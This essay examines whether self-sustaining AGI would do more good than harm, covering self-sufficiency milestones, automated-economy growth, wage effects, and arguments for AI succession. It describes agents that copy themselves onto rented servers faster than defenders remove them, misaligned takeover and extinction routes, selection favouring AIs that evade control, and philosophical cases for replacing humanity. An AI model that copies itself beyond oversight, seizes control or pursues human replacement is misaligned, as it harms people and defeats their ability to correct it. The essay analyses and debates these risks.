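# Would self-sustaining artificial general intelligence do more good than harm?

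## What self-sustaining AI is, and what would count as good or catastrophic

Self-sustaining AI is artificial intelligence that keeps itself running without people. A full version would include machines that mine their own materials and run their own power stations. Nobody has built one, though AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) can already do some of the simpler parts. Some writers expect great benefits, either for humanity or for the machines themselves, while others expect an irreversible catastrophe. They disagree partly about facts, but a fairly large part of the disagreement is about words, since "self-sustaining", "good" and "catastrophe" each have several meanings, and something can fit one meaning without fitting the others.

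Most of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The term has no settled definition. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Some people in the industry, including Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, have speculated that commercial models already qualify, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

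An AI's intelligence is separate from its ability to keep itself running. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which can be copied like any other file. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. But the computer wears out and needs spare parts and electricity, and even a model that can prove theorems stops when the data centre loses power. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) distinguishes intellectual ability from physical upkeep and lists 21 technologies that AI would need for the upkeep, from self-repair to running semiconductor factories.

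### Copying, earning and surviving

Self-copying AI can set up working copies of itself on other computers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent rents a new machine from a cloud provider, sends over its code, keys and memory, and starts the copy. The line of copies persists if new ones appear faster than defenders remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Self-copying doesn't require much intelligence. In the autumn of 1988, a computer virus spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and halted computing at many major American universities and national laboratories. In *Artificial Life*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) used it as an early example of artificial life. The virus copied itself very well, but it earned no money and depended on other people's computers to keep running.

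Self-funding AI earns enough to pay for the computing it runs on. Qu and colleagues put the threshold at break-even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, say a week. The right side is its costs over the same period: running the model, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, but without its costs, this doesn't show that the agent paid its way. Another agent, samiopenlife, has a blog post whose title gives both costs and revenue, *79 days, 2370 spent, 50 earned*. In February 2026, Conway Research launched the Automaton as the first AI that earns its own existence, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026). Its creator, Sigil, describes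 the arrangement this way: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." That describes self-funding well, but a product description is weak evidence that anyone has achieved it.

An agent can fund itself without being able to copy itself. Qu and colleagues point out that if an agent runs on a single rented server, whoever switches off that server stops the agent, however much money it has in its cryptocurrency wallet.

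A self-sufficient AI population would consist of AI systems and the robots, factories and power plants they need to keep multiplying even if every human died. No such population exists. The closest design is probably a lunar factory that a NASA study group sketched in the early 1980s, which Farmer and Belin describe. Starting with about 100 tonnes of equipment, machines would mine aluminium, make their own replacement parts and build more machines. The factory would not have or need an income. It would have to copy itself, but a population that builds its own computers would not necessarily be good at getting onto other people's.

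### Cotra's milestone

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gave the idea of a self-sufficient AI population its current form in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra defines the population as a set of AI systems plus the physical things that sustain them: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could still "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after all humans suddenly died, where "indefinitely" means until they hit hard physical limits.

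This is a demanding test, because just to keep running, the AIs would have to direct many robots to repair the grid and the buildings that house the chips. At first they might fit more copies of themselves onto existing chips by making their code more efficient. After that they would need new chips, so they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers, and put up more buildings and power plants. In the long run they would have to find substitutes for whatever became scarce and prepare for hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

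Cotra prefers "self-sustaining AI" to "AGI" because the older term "practically begs to be watered down". The writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of the time, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"). Cotra disagreed, noting that the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably, but did not think the dispute mattered much. People can agree on a definition that uses a phrase like "cognitive tasks" while picturing very different machines. That is harder when the definition describes a world in which everyone is dead and the power stations are still running, and forecasts of this milestone do differ widely. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

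The milestone also depends on what people have built. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had similarly defined AGI as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans vanished and it found itself in robot bodies, according to Coinlive. Cotra's test doesn't assume that the AI has those bodies, so an AI with every necessary skill would fail if people still maintained the power plants and too few robots were ready to take over. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has found a real disagreement.

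A drawback of so extreme a test is that AI would meet it late. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discussed weaker versions based on how many people a given AI population would still need, and whether those people would need expert knowledge or could be unskilled workers wearing head cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Cotra expects one of these weaker milestones to matter more for policy. A later post on Planned Obsolescence adds a scale on which an industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can just barely produce something, "parity" when losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. For the industry that makes and runs AI, bare self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to adequacy, and Cotra places supremacy well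 past it.

### Why extinction needs self-sufficiency and takeover does not

An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people it serves would want, and misaligned otherwise. If a misaligned AI killed everyone while it still depended on people to repair the power grid, it would soon stop working too. An AI that aims to survive would therefore have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, which makes Cotra's milestone useful for thinking about the worst case.

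That reason to wait applies only to an AI that means to survive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives another that also applies to an AI indifferent to its own future. His Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes how a three-person team looked for ways AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. The team found that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and concluded that the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last is needed because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and something would have to hunt them down after society had begun to collapse. Even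 an AI indifferent to its own future would therefore have to keep running without human support for a while, though not indefinitely.

Takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's will, does not require self-sufficiency. Human rulers already control the farmers and electricians they depend on, and Cotra grants that AI systems might hold robust control while people still did key physical jobs. The systems might not need superhuman ability either. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources. A takeover could also come before self-sufficiency. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this point against Vermeer's team in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that once people have lost control, the AI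 faces no time pressure. The lack of self-sufficient machines therefore gives decent protection against one route to extinction, but very little against takeover.

### An old idea, and what natural selection needs

People worried about machines that multiply long before computers existed. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life and predicted that they would replace humans as rulers of the earth, though they still depended on people for "even the continuance of their species".

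In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, explains the design. A building unit reads a tape of instructions and constructs whatever the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine produces an offspring with its own copy of the tape. Any change to the tape passes to the offspring, which might then be able to do more than its parent. Von Neumann insisted on this feature because crystals also make more of themselves, but without becoming more capable. The design left out fuel and repair, so the machine could copy itself but was not self-sufficient.

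With a tape that can change, the machine meets most of the conditions for natural selection, the spread of inherited traits that make their bearers multiply faster. Natural selection requires that things copy themselves, that the copies differ in ways they pass on, and that some of these differences make some lines multiply faster than others. It doesn't require a biological body or a wish to survive. An AI agent would meet all three conditions if it copied itself along with its working notes, and if better-informed copies earned more money and so made more copies. The 1988 virus did not meet all three. Farmer and Belin observed that random changes to the virus programs of the time almost always broke them, so new varieties had to come from human programmers. They expected later artificial organisms to change much faster than living ones, because a machine that understands its own design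 can alter its offspring on purpose, while biological evolution depends on chance mutations.

In a 1991 book chapter, Farmer and Belin predicted that such organisms would appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought the result could be the ugliest disaster on earth or humanity's most beautiful creation.

### What counts as good, and what counts as catastrophe

Whether self-sustaining AI would be a net good depends on whom we count: people now alive, people over all the generations to come, or all minds, including AI systems if they turn out to have experiences that matter. It also depends on what we compare it with. In *The costs of caution*, Cotra and Piper hope that AI-driven technological progress could save countless lives and make everyone much healthier and richer. If AI that still depended on people could deliver most of that, the gain from letting it become self-sustaining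 would be much smaller.

"Catastrophe" also has a range of meanings. The mildest is large harm from which the world recovers. A more serious one is loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Loss of control need not be permanent, but a takeover is. Extinction is more severe still. Many writers use "existential catastrophe" for either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, so a lasting takeover could qualify even if everyone survived. The choice of meaning can change the answer completely. Vermeer's team, which did not count the collapse of society alone as extinction, judged that an AI that fired every nuclear weapon on earth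 would probably not cause extinction, but most people would still call the result a catastrophe.

Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether self-sustaining AI would do more good than harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both expect a 70% chance that people and AI flourish together, a 20% chance that AI replaces humanity and builds a flourishing civilisation, and a 10% chance that everyone dies and the machines later stop working. Someone who cares about all minds equally, and thinks these AIs would have lives worth living, would see a 90% chance of a good outcome. Someone who cares only about humans would see a 30% chance of extinction. Among people who care only about humans, those who count only people alive today might accept that risk, because everyone alive today would eventually die anyway and AI might give them far longer lives. Those who also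 count future generations might refuse even a much smaller risk, because extinction would prevent all those generations from existing.

In one letter, Butler judged the same forecast both good and catastrophic. Midway through, he promises that the machines will be free of sin and sorrow and will keep people kindly, as people keep horses and dogs, but at the end he calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. Farmer and Belin were closer to the favorable view, and wrote that to shun artificial life without deeper consideration "reflects a shallow anthropocentrism".

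Some people today argue that self-sustaining AI would benefit humanity, because machines that maintain and multiply themselves could supply labour, medicine and wealth on a scale that human workers never could. Defenders of succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the main bearer of civilisation, think the outcome could be good even if no people were left. Those who fear takeover think that misaligned systems able to copy and provide for themselves would take control from people and keep it. Others argue from natural selection that if AI systems copy themselves with variations, the ones that seize resources and evade control would spread, even if none were hostile at first. The most pessimistic position is that no self-sufficient machine population can be safe, however well designed, because sustaining the machines would eventually destroy what people need to live. Sceptics think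 that AI will depend on people for so long that the other arguments have little bearing on any decision now.

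## The case that people would gain

The economic case for self-sustaining AI is that production would no longer be limited by the supply of human workers. A firm can keep buying lathes or excavators, but past some point they stand idle because there is no one to run them. AI that could do the work people do, including building robots, chips and power stations, would let the economy produce more workers as well as more tools. Those workers could build more of both, so output would grow as fast as the machines could multiply. If AI also did research, discoveries would speed up for the same reason. People would gain because there would be far more of nearly everything they want, from medicine to free time.

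### How fast machines could multiply

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses industrial statistics to estimate how fast an economy could grow without human workers. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can expand together while still supplying one another. Binder applied this method to the 2017 tables, replacing human workers with robots and chips that the economy makes for itself, and found that physical output would double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes the result, because they are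 a small part of total output.

The reason is fairly mundane. At present people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment, since additional factories would have nobody to staff them. With robot staff it would pay to reinvest much more. Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, only AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. On cost, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If only 40 hours a week of its work were useful, the payback would take 25 weeks, which is still a very good investment. (Both figures leave out electricity and repairs.)

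Growth compounds, so an economy that grows 3% a year is about a third larger after ten years, while one that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger. Other forecasts fall between these rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years and growth then settles at 18% a year. It also quotes an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Binder also considers a slower version of the automated economy, which reinvests only half its output and doubles every 20 months.

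| Growth | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 18% a year (Korinek and Suh) | 4.2 years | 5.2 times |
| 30% a year (Aschenbrenner) | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| Half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months | 64 times |
| Nearly all output reinvested (Binder) | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Binder's rates measure physical output, whereas the percentages measure GDP, which weights goods by their prices. The difference matters because goods become very cheap when machines make them, and 1,000 times as much steel would not make anyone 1,000 times better off.

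The economy is also unlikely to double ten times in the first ten years of AGI. Binder's simulation of the build-out begins with few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Total production takes several years to double. Electricity supply takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Physical limits would matter later. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy 1,000 times today's size would use roughly a tenth as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

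But people could gain a great deal from much less growth than that. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which would be possible within about a decade of full automation. This is easier to believe than the 1,000-fold figure.

### Bottlenecks, and the evidence so far

Economists who model full automation disagree about the speed. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics are plausible examples of the former, and hospitality of the latter. Restrepo shows that once AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps expanding, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. If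 AI also does the science, the growth rate becomes

g_Y = g_Q (1 + 1/β)

where g_Y is the growth of output, g_Q is the growth of computing power, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With computing power growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, for instance, output would grow 30% a year. That would be extraordinary by past standards, but it is steady growth and not an explosion.

Restrepo and Binder differ mostly because they start from different assumptions. Restrepo assumes a growth rate for computing power and works out what follows, while Binder asks how quickly an automated economy could build more chips, along with everything else. If Binder is right that the whole system can double in a year, Restrepo's formula gives growth at least that fast. Their dispute is about how quickly chip factories, mines and power grids can expand.

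A few jobs that machines can't do might limit growth in the rest of the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) finds this concern throughout the growth models it surveys, from Aghion, Jones and Jones in 2019 to a 2026 paper by Jones that contrasts explosive growth with growth limited by bottlenecks. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the missing tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This reply works well for tasks that most people can learn, but less well if the last tasks need rare skills, such as repairing the machines that make chips, because a laid-off accountant can't learn those in a month.

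Nothing like this growth has begun. The gains so far are mostly in intellectual work. Binder notes that AI systems have produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Physical production still depends on people. Planned Obsolescence points out that removing them from any major sector would cut its output by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters, for example, would sit in the fields. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a historical trend of about 2% a year for world GDP growth, far below any of the forecasts for full automation.

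Slow growth is weak evidence against the argument, however, because the argument concerns an economy in which machines can replace workers almost everywhere, and nobody has observed one. Measured gains can also lag behind real ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes what Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising themselves and the statistics largely miss that investment. The mathematical results are better evidence that AI can speed up discovery. But people ran the systems that produced them and paid for the computing, so the results provide very little evidence about whether independent AI would do better.

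### Who would receive the gains

Automation can raise the average wage even while reducing labour's share of output, if output per worker rises enough. This is because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. Suppose each worker produces $100 of output and labour receives 60% of it, or $60. If automation raises output per worker to $130 and cuts labour's share to 50%, the wage rises to $65. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that something like this has been happening. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share, and estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

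How far this can go depends on how easily AI can replace people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) measures this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when firms can swap one for the other more easily. In its model, labour's share falls whenever σ exceeds 1, but wages fall only when σ exceeds 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is a third, wages keep rising until σ reaches 3, and existing estimates are below that threshold. Under full automation, however, σ could be effectively infinite, and wages in the model would then fall. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages also rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines have taken over all the work. Evidence from partial automation is therefore a poor guide to wages under full or nearly full automation.

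A popular reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the familiar comparison of people to ants. On this view, even an AGI far more capable than people might trade with them, because its time would have other uses.

Suppose a robot can design 100 circuits or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can design 1 circuit or cook 5 meals. The robot is better at both. But in the half hour it would take to cook 5 meals, the robot could design 50 circuits. The robot's owner therefore gains by paying a person anything less than the value of 50 circuits for an hour's cooking. The person can gain too, since they could have designed only one circuit in that hour.

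The same example shows why the wage might not be enough to live on. An hour of the person's cooking is never worth more than half an hour of robot time. If robot time costs $20 an hour, the most anyone will pay the cook is $10 an hour. If mass production cuts the cost of robot time to $1 an hour, the cook can earn at most 50 cents an hour, or $4 for an eight-hour day. Meals would get cheaper too, but growing food takes land and energy, and the owners of the machines would want both for factories and solar farms. If they bid up the price of the land and energy needed to keep one person alive to $10 a day, the trade would still leave both sides better off than no trade, but the cook couldn't live on it. Horses are the usual precedent. After engines arrived, a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it.

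Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result with the same cap on wages. In his model, a worker's wage is capped at the cost of the computing that would replace them. He shows that total wages could not fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could then withdraw to a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more. The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo grants that the proof fails if the zone has to compete for land or energy, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would rise in any case, though this is less reassuring for tenants than for landowners.

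Particular workers can also lose a lot even when total wages don't fall. In Restrepo's model, if computing power limits automation, machines take over work gradually and people have time to move to other jobs. If progress in algorithms limits it instead, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that depended on it.

In the model, labour's share of income goes to zero over time, even if nobody's wage falls. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers together could perform an estimated 10^21 or so operations a second in early 2023, and a human brain may perform 10^15 to 10^18, so the computers matched between a thousand and a million brains. But one estimate of what is eventually possible is 10^54 operations a second, and the brainpower of eight billion people would be a negligible fraction of that. Nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers.

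People could live on that income if they owned the computers or received a share through taxes. Few people own much today. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and above 0.9 for stock ownership. Trammell suggests that it could settle at around 0.95 for incomes after full automation, or climb further if the rich kept saving more and earning better returns. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import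 machinery for their underused workers to operate.

Trammell's remedy is a global and highly progressive tax on capital. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a basic income paid from taxes, and Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. The money would be easy to raise if growth came anywhere near what Binder expects. In an economy 32 times today's size, a tax of about 3% of output would yield as much as the whole economy produces now. It is much less certain that governments would levy such a tax. Binder compares fully automated states to oil states, whose rulers can ignore people they don't need as taxpayers. There is therefore a strong case that the economy would produce enough for everyone to gain, but whether they did would depend on politics.

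### Whether the benefit requires independence

The growth argument depends on machines that can build and run more machines. Growth at full speed almost requires a self-sufficient AI population, since Binder's automated industries use no human labour. But the argument doesn't require the AI to own the factories, keep the profits or choose what to make, because a pension fund, for example, could own a factory that no person works in.

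The benefit may not require full self-sufficiency. Binder's reply about bottlenecks allows 20-fold growth while people still do one task in 20, and giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take somewhat more than ten-fold growth. On those figures, people could keep a twentieth of the work, including work the machines could not run without, and still get most of the gain.

Sigil Wen, who created the Automaton, thinks AI lacks the independence it needs. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's description of its software, says that "the most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server." In Wen's view, AI is now limited by permission rather than intelligence, because an agent has to wait for a person to open an account, approve a payment or authorise a release. An agent with its own wallet could skip the wait. It would also have a reason to be useful, since the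 project's rules allow it to survive only by honest work that others choose to pay for.

According to Cookie's *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (2026), Wen expects the cost of running agents to fall towards zero and their number to reach many times the number of human internet users. Machines would then start most new businesses and hire people for work the machines could not do, mainly in the physical world. Wen cites Mercor, a company whose annual revenue rose from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months by paying human experts to help improve AI. But people founded Mercor, so it is better evidence of demand for human expertise than of machines as employers. Wen also argues, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), that developing such agents in the open is safer than developing them in secret. That is a reason to publish the work if someone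 is going to do it anyway, but it doesn't show that people would gain from it.

Vitalik Buterin replied on 19 February 2026, two days after Wen announced the project. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his opening words, "Bro, this is wrong." His main objection was to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI, roughly how far an AI can go before a person judges whether the result is useful. He wrote that, for now, a longer distance means agents produce slop instead of solving people's problems, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, a longer distance maximises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* also reports the complaint that an agent running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic is hardly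 sovereign. This counts against Wen's description of the product more than against the goal, since a later agent could run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

The feedback objection is more fundamental, because Wen relies on the market to keep agents useful. COAI Research's *Position*, a critique of the Automaton, observes that markets serve people only while people are the customers. If agents mostly sell to other agents, an agent can prosper without doing anything for a human being. How serious this is depends on who owns the agent. A person who owns an agent spends its profits on things people want, while an agent that owns itself keeps the money for more computing and more copies. If nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, as in Restrepo's result, and the computers own themselves, people are left with capped wages and whatever they can tax. Self-ownership therefore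 removes the main reply to the worry about wages.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, makes a broader case for speed. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, founder of the chip company Extropic, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and argues from thermodynamics that civilisations advance by capturing and using more energy. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate between the two men, sums up the position as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would also speed up technology but favour defensive and decentralised kinds. He wants AI to serve as "mecha suits for the human mind", adding to what people can do instead of acting in their place. An accelerationist can accept Binder's whole argument without wanting AI to own anything. The case for speed supports AI independence only if human control slows progress a lot.

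Human supervision might slow growth once AI reaches the stage that Planned Obsolescence calls supremacy, which it has already reached in chess. Suppose supervision made an automated economy double every two years instead of every year. After ten years the economy would be 32 times its starting size instead of 1,024 times, but it would reach ten times its starting size in a little under seven years instead of a little over three. Supervision would therefore delay most of what people need by a few years. That delay would matter, because people would die during it of diseases that a richer world could cure. Binder adds that competition would push countries to keep the delay as short as possible, because a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. This pressure makes AI independence more likely without making it better for people.

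Much of the scientific benefit might not need AI that acts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would build theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer, and people would decide how to act on the answers. Such a system could suggest a drug or predict how a material will behave without having money or a reason to keep itself running. It could not run a mine, so the industrial half of the growth argument would still need machines that act, though Bengio and colleagues suggest that their system could check other AIs' proposed actions for danger. A harder problem is that a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can repeatedly ask it which action would make the most money and connect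 its answers to a bank account.

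## The case that AI successors would be good even without people

Defenders of succession think a self-sufficient AI population could be worth having even without people, whereas in the economic argument people still own the machines and keep some of the work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described such a population in *Mind Children* (1988). Machines would learn to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", and human culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec wrote that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he called the result a "postbiological" future rather than oblivion.

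The idea now has some powerful sympathisers. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software). Torres says in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that machines should replace people. This view is usually called "successionism". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that the name obscures a larger group, who want to replace humanity with altered versions of themselves, for example by copying their minds into computers.

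Moravec wanted both AI successors and a way for people to join them. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, so that the patient can take part in the new civilisation instead of watching it from outside.

### Four reasons that can come apart

People defend succession because they think it is inevitable, because they see AIs as our descendants, because they value intelligence for its own sake, or because they think AIs could live better lives than we do. Someone can accept one of these reasons without accepting the others.

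Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed today's humans. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025): no government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

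I don't think any of Sutton's four points is certain. Countries that agreed on little else managed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the most intelligent people rarely run human societies. But even if all four are right, it doesn't follow that succession would be good. Patel accepted them and still objected that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton granted that the outcome could be good or bad, though a few months earlier he had called it an "unalloyed good" in a Singapore lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

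Some people who think AI rule is inevitable don't want it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule people permanently. This person called it "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other option.

Moravec's title, *Mind Children*, presents AIs as our descendants. Sutton says we can choose to see them as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. But if this is a choice, people who see them as strangers have little reason to change their minds. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* makes the more definite claim that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. That benefit depends on the successors resembling us in the right ways, but not on people disappearing.

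Others value intelligence for its own sake. Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. In a February talk, *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton urged people to embrace the last stage "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Moravec imagined a civilisation spreading out from the sun and "converting nonlife into mind". Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, runs an interview series about "worthy successors". In *Joscha Bach*, Faggella describes them as minds that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Shapiro, in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), takes Faggella's central term, "potentia", to mean something like the spark of life, and says Faggella derives from it a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

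Intelligence alone seems unlikely to make AI successors good. *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no experiences, makes no art, and does science only to make paperclips faster. Anyone who valued only intelligence would have to call this a success.

Most defenders therefore add conditions. In a January 2026 conversation published by NonZero Newsletter (2026), Faggella discussed two traits of a worthy successor and some kinds of succession to avoid. The cosmologist Martin Rees's condition is in the title of his interview with Faggella, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A reader replying to *Alignment and succession*, a post critical of AI succession, agreed that we should distrust any formula for value that a cloud of gas could maximise. But they pointed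 out that someone could want a particular kind of AI to replace people without believing in any such formula.

### Shiller's argument from better lives

The most careful argument for succession comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
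2. We will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
3. Resources are limited, and those that keep people alive would do more good if they supported artificial lives.
4. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, at a comparatively low cost to people now alive.
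6. Therefore, once such minds are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing people with AI successors. Instead, each generation would have fewer children, or have artificial ones. Shiller leaves open whether replacement would be a duty, calling it only "the good and decent thing".

The argument relies heavily on the principle about future generations. Shiller defends it by starting from most people's belief that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own gain. A different energy policy would lead different couples to meet and different children to be born, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would otherwise never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. It must then be wrong because it leads to a future with less well-being.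 But if so, we seem to have the same kind of reason to choose a future with more. Shiller adds that nearly every policy has both good and bad effects in the far future, so if only the bad effects counted, almost no policy would be acceptable.

This is a good reply to someone who denies that we have any reason to benefit future people, but it is less effective against someone who cares about the survival of a particular community. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the principle on these grounds. It opposes replacing humanity just as it opposes sterilising or killing one's family to make way for smarter, kinder people, though it allows that very gradual improvement might be acceptable. Shiller replies that attachment to our own species is like bias towards our own race or sex. That is fair against someone who would ignore an AI's suffering, but Welsh speakers, for example, can want Welsh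 to survive without thinking that English speakers matter less.

Other critics doubt that the new lives would be better. *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (Vaccari, 2019) questions the related claim that posthumans would be better off than present humans. Shiller considers the possibility that our imperfections give life depth, and answers that designers could include whichever imperfections helped, since it is very unlikely that people already have exactly the right amount of misery.

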